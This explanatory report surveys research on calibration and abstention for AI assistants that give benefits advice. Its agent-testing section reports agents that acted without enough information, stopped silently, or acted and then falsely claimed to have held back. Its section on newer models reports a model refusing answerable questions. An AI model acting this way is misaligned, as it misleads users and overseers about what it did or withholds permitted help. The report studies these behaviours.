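Even a good token score measures how expected the words were, not whether they are true. A model trained on hundreds of web pages that give the old upper age for the SNAP time limit will assign "54" a high probability.

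### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the kind of recent, small model that an operator might choose because it is cheap.

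Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. In a harder test with folders of financial documents, Sánchez found that models stated much the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

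Smaller models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models trained with reinforcement learning stated their confidence poorly, and their token probabilities were usually a better guide. An instruction such as "refer the user if you are less than 90% sure" relies on the model judging its own confidence accurately, so an operator should test this on the model it runs.

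### Agreement and semantic entropy

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. A developer can put the same question to it ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and use the share of answers that agree as a score. This is easy for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "yes, report it by the 10th" and "you must tell the agency within ten days of the month's end" look different but may amount to the same advice. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning. If a share p₁ falls in the first group, p₂ in the second and so on, then

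semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

If seven of the ten answers say the woman must report her hours and three say she does not have to, the entropy is about 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero.

It is also zero if all ten answers are wrong in the same way. *Semantic Energy* (2025) raises this objection, noting that language models are very prone to repeating the same wrong answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with four models and seven sets of questions, usually taking ten answers to each question. Among the questions that a model got wrong by making something up, the share whose answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

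With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A score that combined token uncertainty with the variation in confidence across the ten answers had a higher AUROC, between 0.56 and 0.81. On finance and law questions, the set closest to benefits advice, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 and the combined score 0.72. No method was best on every set, and the best one on each set had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. At an AUROC of 0.75, a method given one correct and one incorrect answer would still rank the incorrect one as more trustworthy about a quarter of the time.

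The grouping may partly explain the poor result. On the financial summaries, replacing hard groups with degrees of similarity in the entropy calculation raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75. The hard groups had probably put together answers that differed in a name or a figure. In benefits advice a figure may be the whole answer, so a developer should check that "under 14" and "under 18" don't fall into the same group.

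Retrieval makes agreement less informative, because all ten answers may come from the same outdated page.

### Checking an answer against official text

Another check breaks the answer into claims, finds the passage each claim rests on, and has a person or a second model judge whether the passage supports it. This can flag a single bad sentence in a good answer, which one overall score can't do. Sánchez calls the trace from a claim to its passage a "receipt", and argues for it partly because a model once surrounded accurate figures with invented explanations.

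Sánchez's document test shows how retrieval can fail. Six leading models answered 41 questions, three times each, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents mixed into a full folder. All six were less accurate with the full folder. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. On questions that needed five linked look-ups, accuracy with the full folder ranged from 38% to 71%. An audit found that some of the study's conclusions were sensitive to how the automatic grader marked answers. Advice on reporting hours can also need several look-ups, since the federal rule, the state's choice of reporting system and a recent memo to staff may be on different websites. Sánchez did not test whether asking for receipts makes answers more accurate.

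Even when an answer follows from the page it cites, the rule on that page may not apply to the person asking. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but models correctly abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones, 47.7% instead of 54.7%. They did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where they abstained 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. Models were more likely to abstain when search results included explicit statements that the answer was unknown, but an official page rarely indicates which facts a particular reader has left out.

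Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, draw a distinction that applies to every signal described so far. Calibration concerns how sure a model should be, given the information it has, whereas an official handling a claim must first settle whether there is enough information to decide at all. If the woman has not mentioned her six-year-old, an assistant can be confident, consistent and faithful to the manual and still give her the wrong answer. (The next section covers tests of whether models notice such gaps.)

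### Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain instead of using a separate score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of this training came largely from the models becoming better at answering, with little improvement in choosing when to abstain. Later training can also change when a model abstains. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model standard mathematics training, which raised its accuracy in mathematics from 46.6% to 67.2%. When instructed to abstain where necessary, the model then abstained on 49.9% of the questions it should have declined, down from 59.5%. Without the instruction, that share rose from 38.7% to 45.2%, so the effect depended on the prompt.

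An advice service can adjust a separate threshold quickly, whereas changing abstention behaviour built into the model requires retraining. When the helpline is overloaded and referrals start to fail, for example, an operator can lower the threshold the same afternoon so that the assistant refers fewer people.

### Putting a guarantee on a threshold

In the invented table, a threshold of 0.80 left 10 errors among 500 answers. The observed error rate is 2%, but the operator may have been lucky with the sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact formula for how bad the true rate could plausibly be. It finds the rate b at which 10 or fewer errors in 500 would occur only 5% of the time:

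Σ (from j = 0 to 10) C(500, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(500 − j) = 0.05

Here C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of 500. The solution is about 3.4%. An operator that always calculates its bound this way will set it below the true error rate in at most 5% of samples.

This holds only if the operator chose 0.80 before seeing the results. If it chose 0.80 because of the 2% error rate, it may have picked the row where chance lowered the error rate most. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. With four thresholds, each gets 1.25%, and the bound for 10 errors in 500 rises to about 3.9%. The operator could instead choose a threshold on one sample and calculate the bound on a fresh one.

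Conformal risk control chooses the threshold automatically. The operator sets a tolerable error rate, and the method uses checked examples to find the threshold that lets the assistant answer the most questions while keeping the error rate within that limit. The method needs no theory of how the model works, but it assumes that the checked and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without anyone being able to tell which were which.

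*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on three small models answering school science questions. The method was set to allow an error rate of up to 10%, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. Across 500 random splits of the data, the error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, depending on the model, which is about twice the allowed frequency. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of about 586 checked questions. The method also chose its threshold from 100 candidates without correcting for the number tried, which probably contributed.

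### When the guarantee stops holding

An advice service often breaks the assumption of exchangeability, for example when the law changes. Suppose staff had checked the 500 answers before the upper age for the SNAP time limit rose to 64. After the change, the unchanged model would still answer that the limit did not apply to a woman of 60, with the same high score, and the 3.4% would be valid only for the old rule.

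The operator can also invalidate a threshold just by rewriting the model's instructions. When Salem and colleagues asked one model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold cut this to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. They estimate that a few hundred newly checked examples are enough to reset the threshold, which seems a modest amount of work after each change of model, prompt or law.

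The mix of people who ask may also change. Suppose that 400 of the 500 answers went to people with steady hours and contained 4 errors (1%), while the other 100 went to people with irregular hours and contained 6 (6%). If employers then cut shifts and half of all answers go to people with irregular hours, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, which is above the bound, even though the model is no less accurate for either group.

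Salem and colleagues tested a similar shift. They set a threshold on equal parts easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mixture in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for one model, 32% for another and 15% for the third. The third model exceeded it least often partly because it answered so few questions to begin with. The hard questions were those on which the model had been least certain, which might have biased the result. But when they used a different model's scores to define difficulty, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

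Even if the people asking stay the same, a bound on the average error rate doesn't limit the error rate within a subgroup. For the people with irregular hours, 6 errors in 100 give an upper bound of about 11.5%, more than three times the overall bound. Setting a separate threshold for each group helps. Salem and colleagues' version, which also made the guarantee hold for every group at once, stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the models, but their coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% and from 69.5% to 47.5%.

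Separate thresholds also require enough checked answers for every group. To show with the exact formula that a group's error rate is below 2%, an operator needs at least 149 checked answers for that group, all correct. A national agency can collect that many for Spanish speakers but may struggle to do so for widowed carers who speak Tigrinya.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that withholding the least certain answers often helps least where the model is weakest. They used five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then do badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who have not yet been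 treated. The researchers grouped the examples in each dataset by correct answer and by whether the shortcut was present, trained standard models, and tracked each group's accuracy as the models abstained more.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65% with no abstention to 75% when the model answered only half the questions. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Every group gained, but the worst-served group's error rate went from about one and a half times the next group's to five times. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

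A confidence threshold removes the model's least confident answers first, so it helps a group if the model's errors about that group have low confidence. If the model is wrong about a group with high confidence and right only with low confidence, the threshold removes the right answers and keeps the errors. Jones and colleagues proved that, for confidence distributions of a common symmetrical shape, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time for that group, and lowers it otherwise.

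They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions, spread randomly across the groups. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-served group. To try to fix this, they trained the model to minimise its error on whichever group it served worst. Accuracy was then similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining improved it for all of them. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

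These were image and text classifiers that predate current language models, and the researchers chose datasets with known shortcuts. The size of the gaps therefore doesn't transfer to an advice assistant, but the mechanism could well transfer. For example, a model trained mostly on text about employees may give a self-employed cleaner the employees' rule without any sign of doubt.

Later work has examined whether models abstain more often for some groups than others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly and that abstain on a fifth of cases. Abstention rates were nearly equal by gender, at 19% to 22%, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to how hard each group is to predict, and so does not consider it unfair. These figures don't contradict Jones and colleagues,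 since two groups can have equal abstention rates but very different error rates in cases where the model doesn't abstain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups, and proposes a classifier that tests its predictions against the evidence for every subgroup in the data.

Even if an advice assistant referred every group equally often, the burden would not be equal, because some groups are much less likely to get through to anyone. Many assistants are also used anonymously, so their logs don't record who was asking. To find out whether abstention is widening a gap between groups, an operator would probably have to recruit testers from the groups it is worried about and check both the answers and the referrals they get.

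## Tests of whether models notice that facts are missing

People who ask for help often leave out the fact that decides their case because they don't know it matters. The woman whose employer cut her hours may describe her job and her rent but not mention how old her son is. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who handle legal problems without a lawyer, argues that a model should then ask a question or withhold a definite answer. It cites an experiment in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently assumed a value for the missing fact and answered.

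### The Colorado unemployment cases

Afane and colleagues tested for this failure in US unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In Colorado, officials called adjudicators decide who qualifies. The state's labour department gave the researchers the materials it uses to teach adjudicators when they have enough facts to decide. The researchers used these to write 250 questions. Of these, 111 included every fact needed for a decision. The other 139 left out one to four decisive facts, so the right response was to defer by answering "inconclusive".

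The researchers used RAG to give the same statutes, regulations and official guidance to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about uploaded documents. Their standard prompt requested a clear determination and did not mention that a case might lack facts. For three of the models, they also used a longer prompt with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to identify that information. The last row of the table shows results for SPEC, the researchers' own method, running on Sonnet 4.5.

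| System | Prompt | Right on complete cases | Deferred on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Standard | 90% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | Standard | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | Standard | 85% | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Told to defer | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | Told to defer | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | Told to defer | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC on Sonnet 4.5 | Checklist | 89% | 89% |

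With the standard prompt, Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. From an advice assistant, this would be a false "no". The prompt partly caused this, since it asked for a determination and offered no alternative, but an operator who wants short, clear answers could easily write a similar one.

The models did worst when only one fact was missing. In those cases, Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred 7% of the time. When four facts were missing, GPT 5.2 deferred 70% of the time. A vague one-line question may therefore be safer than a careful paragraph that omits one detail, because the paragraph looks complete.

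### How SPEC works

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It makes the model work out which facts a decision needs before it can decide anything. One of the paper's examples is a worker whose employer cut her pay from $35 to $25 an hour and called the cut permanent. She quit within a week. Similar jobs nearby pay $32 to $38. SPEC would handle her case in five steps:

1. **Retrieve the rules.** The system extracts whole passages from the statutes, official guide and case law, keeping their exact wording and drawing no conclusions.
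2. **List the requirements.** A first model call, or "agent", turns the passages into a checklist. For this worker, the pay cut must have been unreasonable, and she must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms.
3. **Match each requirement to a stated fact.** A second agent quotes the fact that satisfies each item or marks the item as unaddressed. The wage figures help to show whether the cut was unreasonable. But the account doesn't mention whether the employer cut everybody's pay or only hers, or whether she objected before quitting.
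4. **Review the gaps.** A third agent checks the second one's work. It can reject a match that is too weak in law, or dismiss a gap if the fact can reasonably be inferred or would not change the outcome.
5. **Decide, or name what is missing.** If no critical gap remains, the system gives a determination. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that an official should ask for.

The agents accept what the case states unless another stated fact contradicts it, so they don't demand proof of everything. They also infer nothing from what the case leaves out. If the worker and the employer disagree on a decisive point, the agents treat the disagreement as a critical gap.

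The researchers then removed parts of SPEC to see which mattered. A single agent doing all three jobs still deferred on 75% of incomplete cases, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.5 under the longer prompt and 8% under the standard one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the checklist itself. Merging the reviewer with the fact-matcher gave 70%, and merging the first two agents gave 73%. Using fixed instructions instead of having the system write new ones for each question gave 83%. Accuracy on complete cases stayed between 83% and 86% in all four versions, so the separate stages mainly help the system notice gaps. They also use more computing time, and a charity that couldn't afford several model calls per question could still get much of the benefit from one.

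Afane and colleagues tested five general reasoning techniques on GPT 5.2, and all of them made the model less likely to defer when facts were missing. With the longer prompt alone, it deferred on 90% of incomplete cases and was right on 68% of complete ones. Adding a reasoning technique to that prompt cut deferrals to between 49% and 64%. Chain-of-thought, which has the model reason step by step, raised accuracy on complete cases to 87%, but the model deferred on only 57% of incomplete ones. When the researchers added instructions to look for gaps, the model deferred more often but got fewer complete cases right. With those instructions, tree-of-thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, deferred on 96% of incomplete cases but was right on only 53% of complete ones.

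SPEC did not remove this tension for every model either. It made GPT 5.2 quick to defer but also more cautious on complete cases, while Gemini 3 still tended to decide too readily. The matching 89% scores were Sonnet 4.5's.

### What a missed decision costs

GPT 5.2 shows the trade-off between deciding and deferring most clearly. Instructions to defer raised its correct deferrals from 30% to 90%, but cut its accuracy on complete cases from 85% to 68%. Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how many cases are incomplete and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

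In 1,000 cases with the test's mix, 560 are incomplete and 440 are complete. The instructions prevent 336 premature decisions (60% of 560) and lose about 75 correct ones (17% of 440). They do more good than harm if a premature decision costs more than 75/336, or about 0.22, times as much as a lost correct one. If only 10% of cases are incomplete, the instructions prevent 60 premature decisions and lose 153 correct ones, so a premature decision must cost more than 2.55 times as much. In general, if s is the share of incomplete cases and c is this ratio of costs, the instructions pay when

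c > 0.17(1 − s) / 0.60s

These thresholds are rough and apply to only one model. The 17-point drop comes from about 19 questions, and sampling error alone could put the 2.55 anywhere from about 1 to 4. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases and gained 50 on incomplete ones, so its threshold is 0.36 when 10% of cases are incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, so it faced no trade-off. An operator should measure its own model before deciding that caution is not worthwhile.

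Afane and colleagues suggest that real claims are incomplete even more often than their test cases. They cite *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), in which eight Colorado adjudicators worked through 200 past claims and asked for more facts in 87% of them. If 87% of claims are incomplete, the threshold for GPT 5.2 falls to about 0.04, and almost any concern about premature decisions would justify the instructions. But the rate across all claims is probably lower. In all 200 claims the worker had quit, and Magesh and colleagues note that other claims, such as a layoff the employer doesn't dispute, need little or no follow-up. The sample was also stratified partly by whether officials had originally followed up.

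The share of questions to an advice assistant that depend on personal facts will vary by topic. Answering "Do I have to report this?" requires several such facts, while "What is the upper age for the time limit?" can be answered without any. Caseworkers could estimate the share by labelling a few hundred past questions.

The ratio of harm prevented to harm added depends on what happens after the assistant defers. Suppose half of all premature answers are wrong and a wrong answer does 400 units of harm, as in the earlier high-stakes example. With the phone line open, a referral does an expected 60 units of harm. Replacing a premature answer with a referral therefore prevents 140 units (half of 400, minus 60), while replacing a correct answer adds 60. The ratio is about 2.3, well above the 0.22 needed when 56% of cases are incomplete but just below the 2.55 needed when 10% are. With the line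 jammed, a referral does 180 units of harm, so replacing a premature answer prevents only 20 and the ratio falls to 0.11. The instructions would then do more harm than good at either share of incomplete cases.

An assistant that asks for the missing fact avoids most of this drawback. If the woman can reply with her son's age in a few seconds, an unnecessary question barely inconveniences her, and the case for checking is strong even if few users' questions are incomplete. SPEC's list of gaps is a natural source of questions to ask, but the Colorado test covered only the list, not what happens when somebody answers.

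Choosing what to ask is a separate skill. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a set of logic and maths problems with a missing variable, on which models picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even when they could solve the complete problem. They also cite MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations in which models' diagnoses were 11% worse when they were prompted to ask questions than when they diagnosed at once. A checklist drawn from the rules might work better because it lists the relevant facts in advance, but it would need to be tested with claimants.

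The Colorado study has several other limitations for advice services. It covers one program in one state, and the team that invented SPEC also wrote the test. The researchers made incomplete cases by deleting facts, whereas real accounts are often vague or contradictory, and people may disagree about which facts are legally relevant. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

Adjudication also differs from advice. After an "inconclusive" result, an adjudicator can send the employer a questionnaire to get the missing fact. The same result helps a person seeking advice only if the assistant tells her what to find out or whom to contact. The method also depends on a detailed official guide. Colorado's is not public, and a charity building its own assistant may have no equivalent.

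### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in deferrals under step-by-step reasoning outside unemployment law, across 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others have an unclear meaning or lack a necessary detail. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The maths and science questions are standard problems with everything before the final question deleted.

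They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. They counted requests for clarification and partial answers as abstentions, a broader definition than Majithia and colleagues used. A small language model judged each response and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so slight differences between models mean little.

Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse even in maths and science, which their training had emphasised. When allowed to reason for longer, one of them solved more of the answerable problems but abstained less on some of the unanswerable ones.

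Models often noted in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented a value and gave a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures whether a model detects a missing condition separately from whether it abstains. An operator could scan the reasoning for such remarks and hold back the answer, but this would cause false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in what they judged, more of the apparent abstentions were on questions the model should have answered.

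One simple remedy is a system prompt that describes when a model should not answer. This raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning during training also improves abstention when a task lacks information. That result and the age of the models in *AbstentionBench*, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are good reasons not to assume that every reasoning model has the same weakness.

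### Assistants that can act

Some assistants can also fill in a form, book an appointment or send a change report to an agency, so a premature step may take effect before anybody notices the missing fact. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents in 42 simulated environments, where the models used software tools to carry out tasks.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other differs in a single respect that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%.

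The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. When the instruction left out a necessary detail, the case closest to an incomplete benefits question, scores averaged 51% and ranged from 34.2% for Gemini 3 Flash to 69.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents were much better at noticing when they lacked a suitable tool. They can compare the task with a list of their tools, but a user's message does not list the facts it omits. SPEC's checklist provides a comparable list for facts.

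The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should have refused or queried. A model that could complete a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version of it. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that is good at filling in forms will notice when it shouldn't fill one in yet.

The failures would also affect claimants differently. In 19.7% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it went ahead and gave no warning. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never told the user it had stopped. Someone who had asked such an agent to report her reduced hours might believe it had filed the report, and miss the deadline. In 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions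 for rebooking it contradicted each other.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, attribute this behaviour to "compliance bias". They argue that training and tests both reward going ahead by default, even when an agent lacks the information or authority to act safely. According to Liu and colleagues, the same two researchers propose a checkpoint that blocks an action when something is missing, then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the task to a human. For an assistant that sends reports to an agency, a software block would be safer than an instruction in the prompt, because the model can't override the block.

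### Newer models

Newer models often notice an obvious gap. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did not make up the missing content on 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled blank. But a missing attachment is much easier to notice than a child the user never mentioned, because the prompt refers to the attachment.

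Several of the latest models instead abstain too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images, including 12 that they could not answer from the evidence provided. Ten models abstained correctly in at least 30 of 36 runs on those 12 questions, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also abstained, usually without looking at an image, in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that required recognising something in an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

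Counting abstentions alone can make a model look careful even if it abstains just as often when the right answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing eight models on two forms of each of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. One form included the right answer, the other replaced it with a wrong one, and both let the model abstain. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the right answer was there, and only 11.1 percentage points more often when it wasn't. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rise was similar, at 10.8 points. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra almost never abstained when the right answer was available. The average rise across all eight models was only about five points.

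Astra's caution had some value, since it had the highest accuracy of the eight models on the questions it answered. The caution may also have reflected a lack of knowledge, because a model that hasn't learned the finding can't detect whether the right option is missing. The test therefore partly measures knowledge. An advice assistant given the official rules has an easier task in that respect, but it still has to identify which personal facts those rules require.

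*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes closer to this by withdrawing the data that a model needs. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions on 18 scientific tasks, with the option to answer that the data were insufficient. The model never chose that option when it had the original data, and chose it in 59% of runs after the researchers withdrew the decisive data. This is a much better separation than in the Arctic test, but the model still gave an answer that the data could not support in about two in five of the runs with withdrawn data.

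OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra*, its page on the model, that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the reply could change the outcome. An advice service would want this behaviour, which matches the rule for clarifying questions that follows from decision theory. It is unclear whether Astra behaves this way with benefits questions, since satellite images and Arctic research are very different from a household's reporting duties. Afane and colleagues have published their 250 questions, so an operator could at least run them on the model it plans to use.

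A benefits test can itself be flawed, however. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines ShARC, a collection of questions about applying written rules. In two of its records, a person in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks whether she qualifies for a benefit program. One requirement is that she be Native American, and she hasn't said whether she is. The rule, the question and her stated circumstances are identical in both records. The correct answer in one is to ask her, but in the other it is "No", because a note that the model isn't given records that she isn't Native American. A model that sensibly asks her both times is marked wrong once, and tuning an assistant to such scores would partly teach it to guess.

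An operator writing its own test can avoid this by having caseworkers agree on the right response using only the information the assistant will see. It should also include each question twice, once complete and once with a decisive fact removed, so that an assistant that always refers people or always answers would fail half the test.

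## Tests of accuracy on benefits, tax and immigration questions

An assistant can have every fact it needs and still get the rule wrong. An operator needs to know how often this happens and on which subjects before deciding which questions to refer to a caseworker. Since 2025, several groups have tested models on food assistance, UK public services, tax returns and visas.

### Food assistance in the United States

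*Public Benefits Bench* (June 2026) is a test of 459 SNAP scenarios covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, developed it with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America. Each scenario has an opening question, background about the client, and a rubric of about seven things a reliable answer should contain. SNAP policy experts checked the rubrics. In one scenario, a client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and gives the size of the bonus only later in the conversation. The published scores are based on 230 randomly selected scenarios.

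In each test, one model answers the questions, GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 marks the conversation against the rubric. In its original study, Vals AI ran each model with and without web search, and with and without a conversation after the first reply. It has tested models added since then only with both web search and conversation. The table shows the average share of rubric criteria met by the models that Vals AI ran in all four ways, in the current version of the test and in an earlier one that it has since archived.

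| What the model could do | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once, no web search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Reply once, with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Hold a conversation, no web search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Hold a conversation, with web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In the current version, conversation adds 24.5 points and web search only 4.5. Vals AI concludes that models become more accurate the more they question people as a caseworker would. But in the earlier version, each added only about seven points. Scores with both conversation and web search hardly changed between versions, while scores for a single reply fell sharply, and Vals AI does not explain why. Conversation added more than web search in both versions, so an operator can reasonably prefer an assistant that holds a conversation, but the 24.5-point gain is uncertain.

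### What the score measures

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93%, on 12 October 2026. It still ranked first, at 77%, on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page, which includes news from 12 November.

This is the share of rubric criteria met, not p, the chance that an answer is right. The archived page conflates the two when it describes a score of 71.7% as giving correct answers 71.7% of the time. If every rubric had seven criteria and a model met each one independently 77% of the time, it would meet all seven in only about 16% of conversations. In practice failures probably cluster, so the share of complete answers could be much higher, up to 77%. It could also be zero, if every answer missed one or two criteria. How much a missed criterion matters depends on whether it was a reporting deadline or a tip about checking the balance.

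The marking adds more uncertainty. Vals AI compared Claude Opus 4.7's marks with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria from 20 conversations, and the two agreed 80.6% of the time. The model was more often too strict than too lenient, failing 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passing 7 that they had failed. True scores may therefore be a few points higher than the published ones. A gap as small as the two points between Claude Opus 5 and second-placed Claude Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that one is more accurate than the other.

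Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, six points below Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, compared with 66.51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is another reason to recheck an assistant whenever its model changes. Speed is also a problem. Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per question, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took a little over three minutes and scored 65.29%. Few people will wait half an hour for a chat reply, although Vals AI notes that callers to state offices routinely wait more than an hour.

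Vals AI concludes that no general-purpose model is reliable enough for SNAP guidance, and it advises states to steer residents towards trusted sources. But it published no scores for human caseworkers on the same rubrics, so a score of 77% isn't enough to tell whether a person would be better off with a referral.

### A partial answer about Missouri

In the one full conversation Vals AI has published, a client in Missouri asks how long she can use the money left on her SNAP card after she stops being eligible. Under federal rules, states must remove unused benefits after 274 days (about nine months). A state can count those days either from the household's last purchase or refund, or from the date it issued each month's benefits. Continuing to use the card keeps old benefits from expiring only if the state counts from the last purchase or refund.

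The model searched Missouri's public pages but could not find which rule the state uses. It told her this, and that the state's policy memos were behind a password. It then advised her to spend each deposit within nine months of receiving it, which is safe under either rule. When she mentioned deposits from 10 May and 7 June 2026, it calculated that they could expire around 8 February and 8 March 2027, and suggested spending everything by late January.

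It also prepared the referral by giving her the exact question to ask the Family Support Division, the state agency that runs SNAP in Missouri. It warned her that the card company's helpline staff can see balances but generally can't answer policy questions. Because she couldn't call during office hours, it suggested uploading a letter and asking for a written reply.

This approach works whenever one action satisfies every rule that might apply. The woman whose hours have been cut should usually report the cut by the earliest deadline that might apply, unless reporting could hurt her, for instance because of someone's immigration status. If the possible rules require opposite actions, no advice is safe, and the assistant should refer her to a caseworker.

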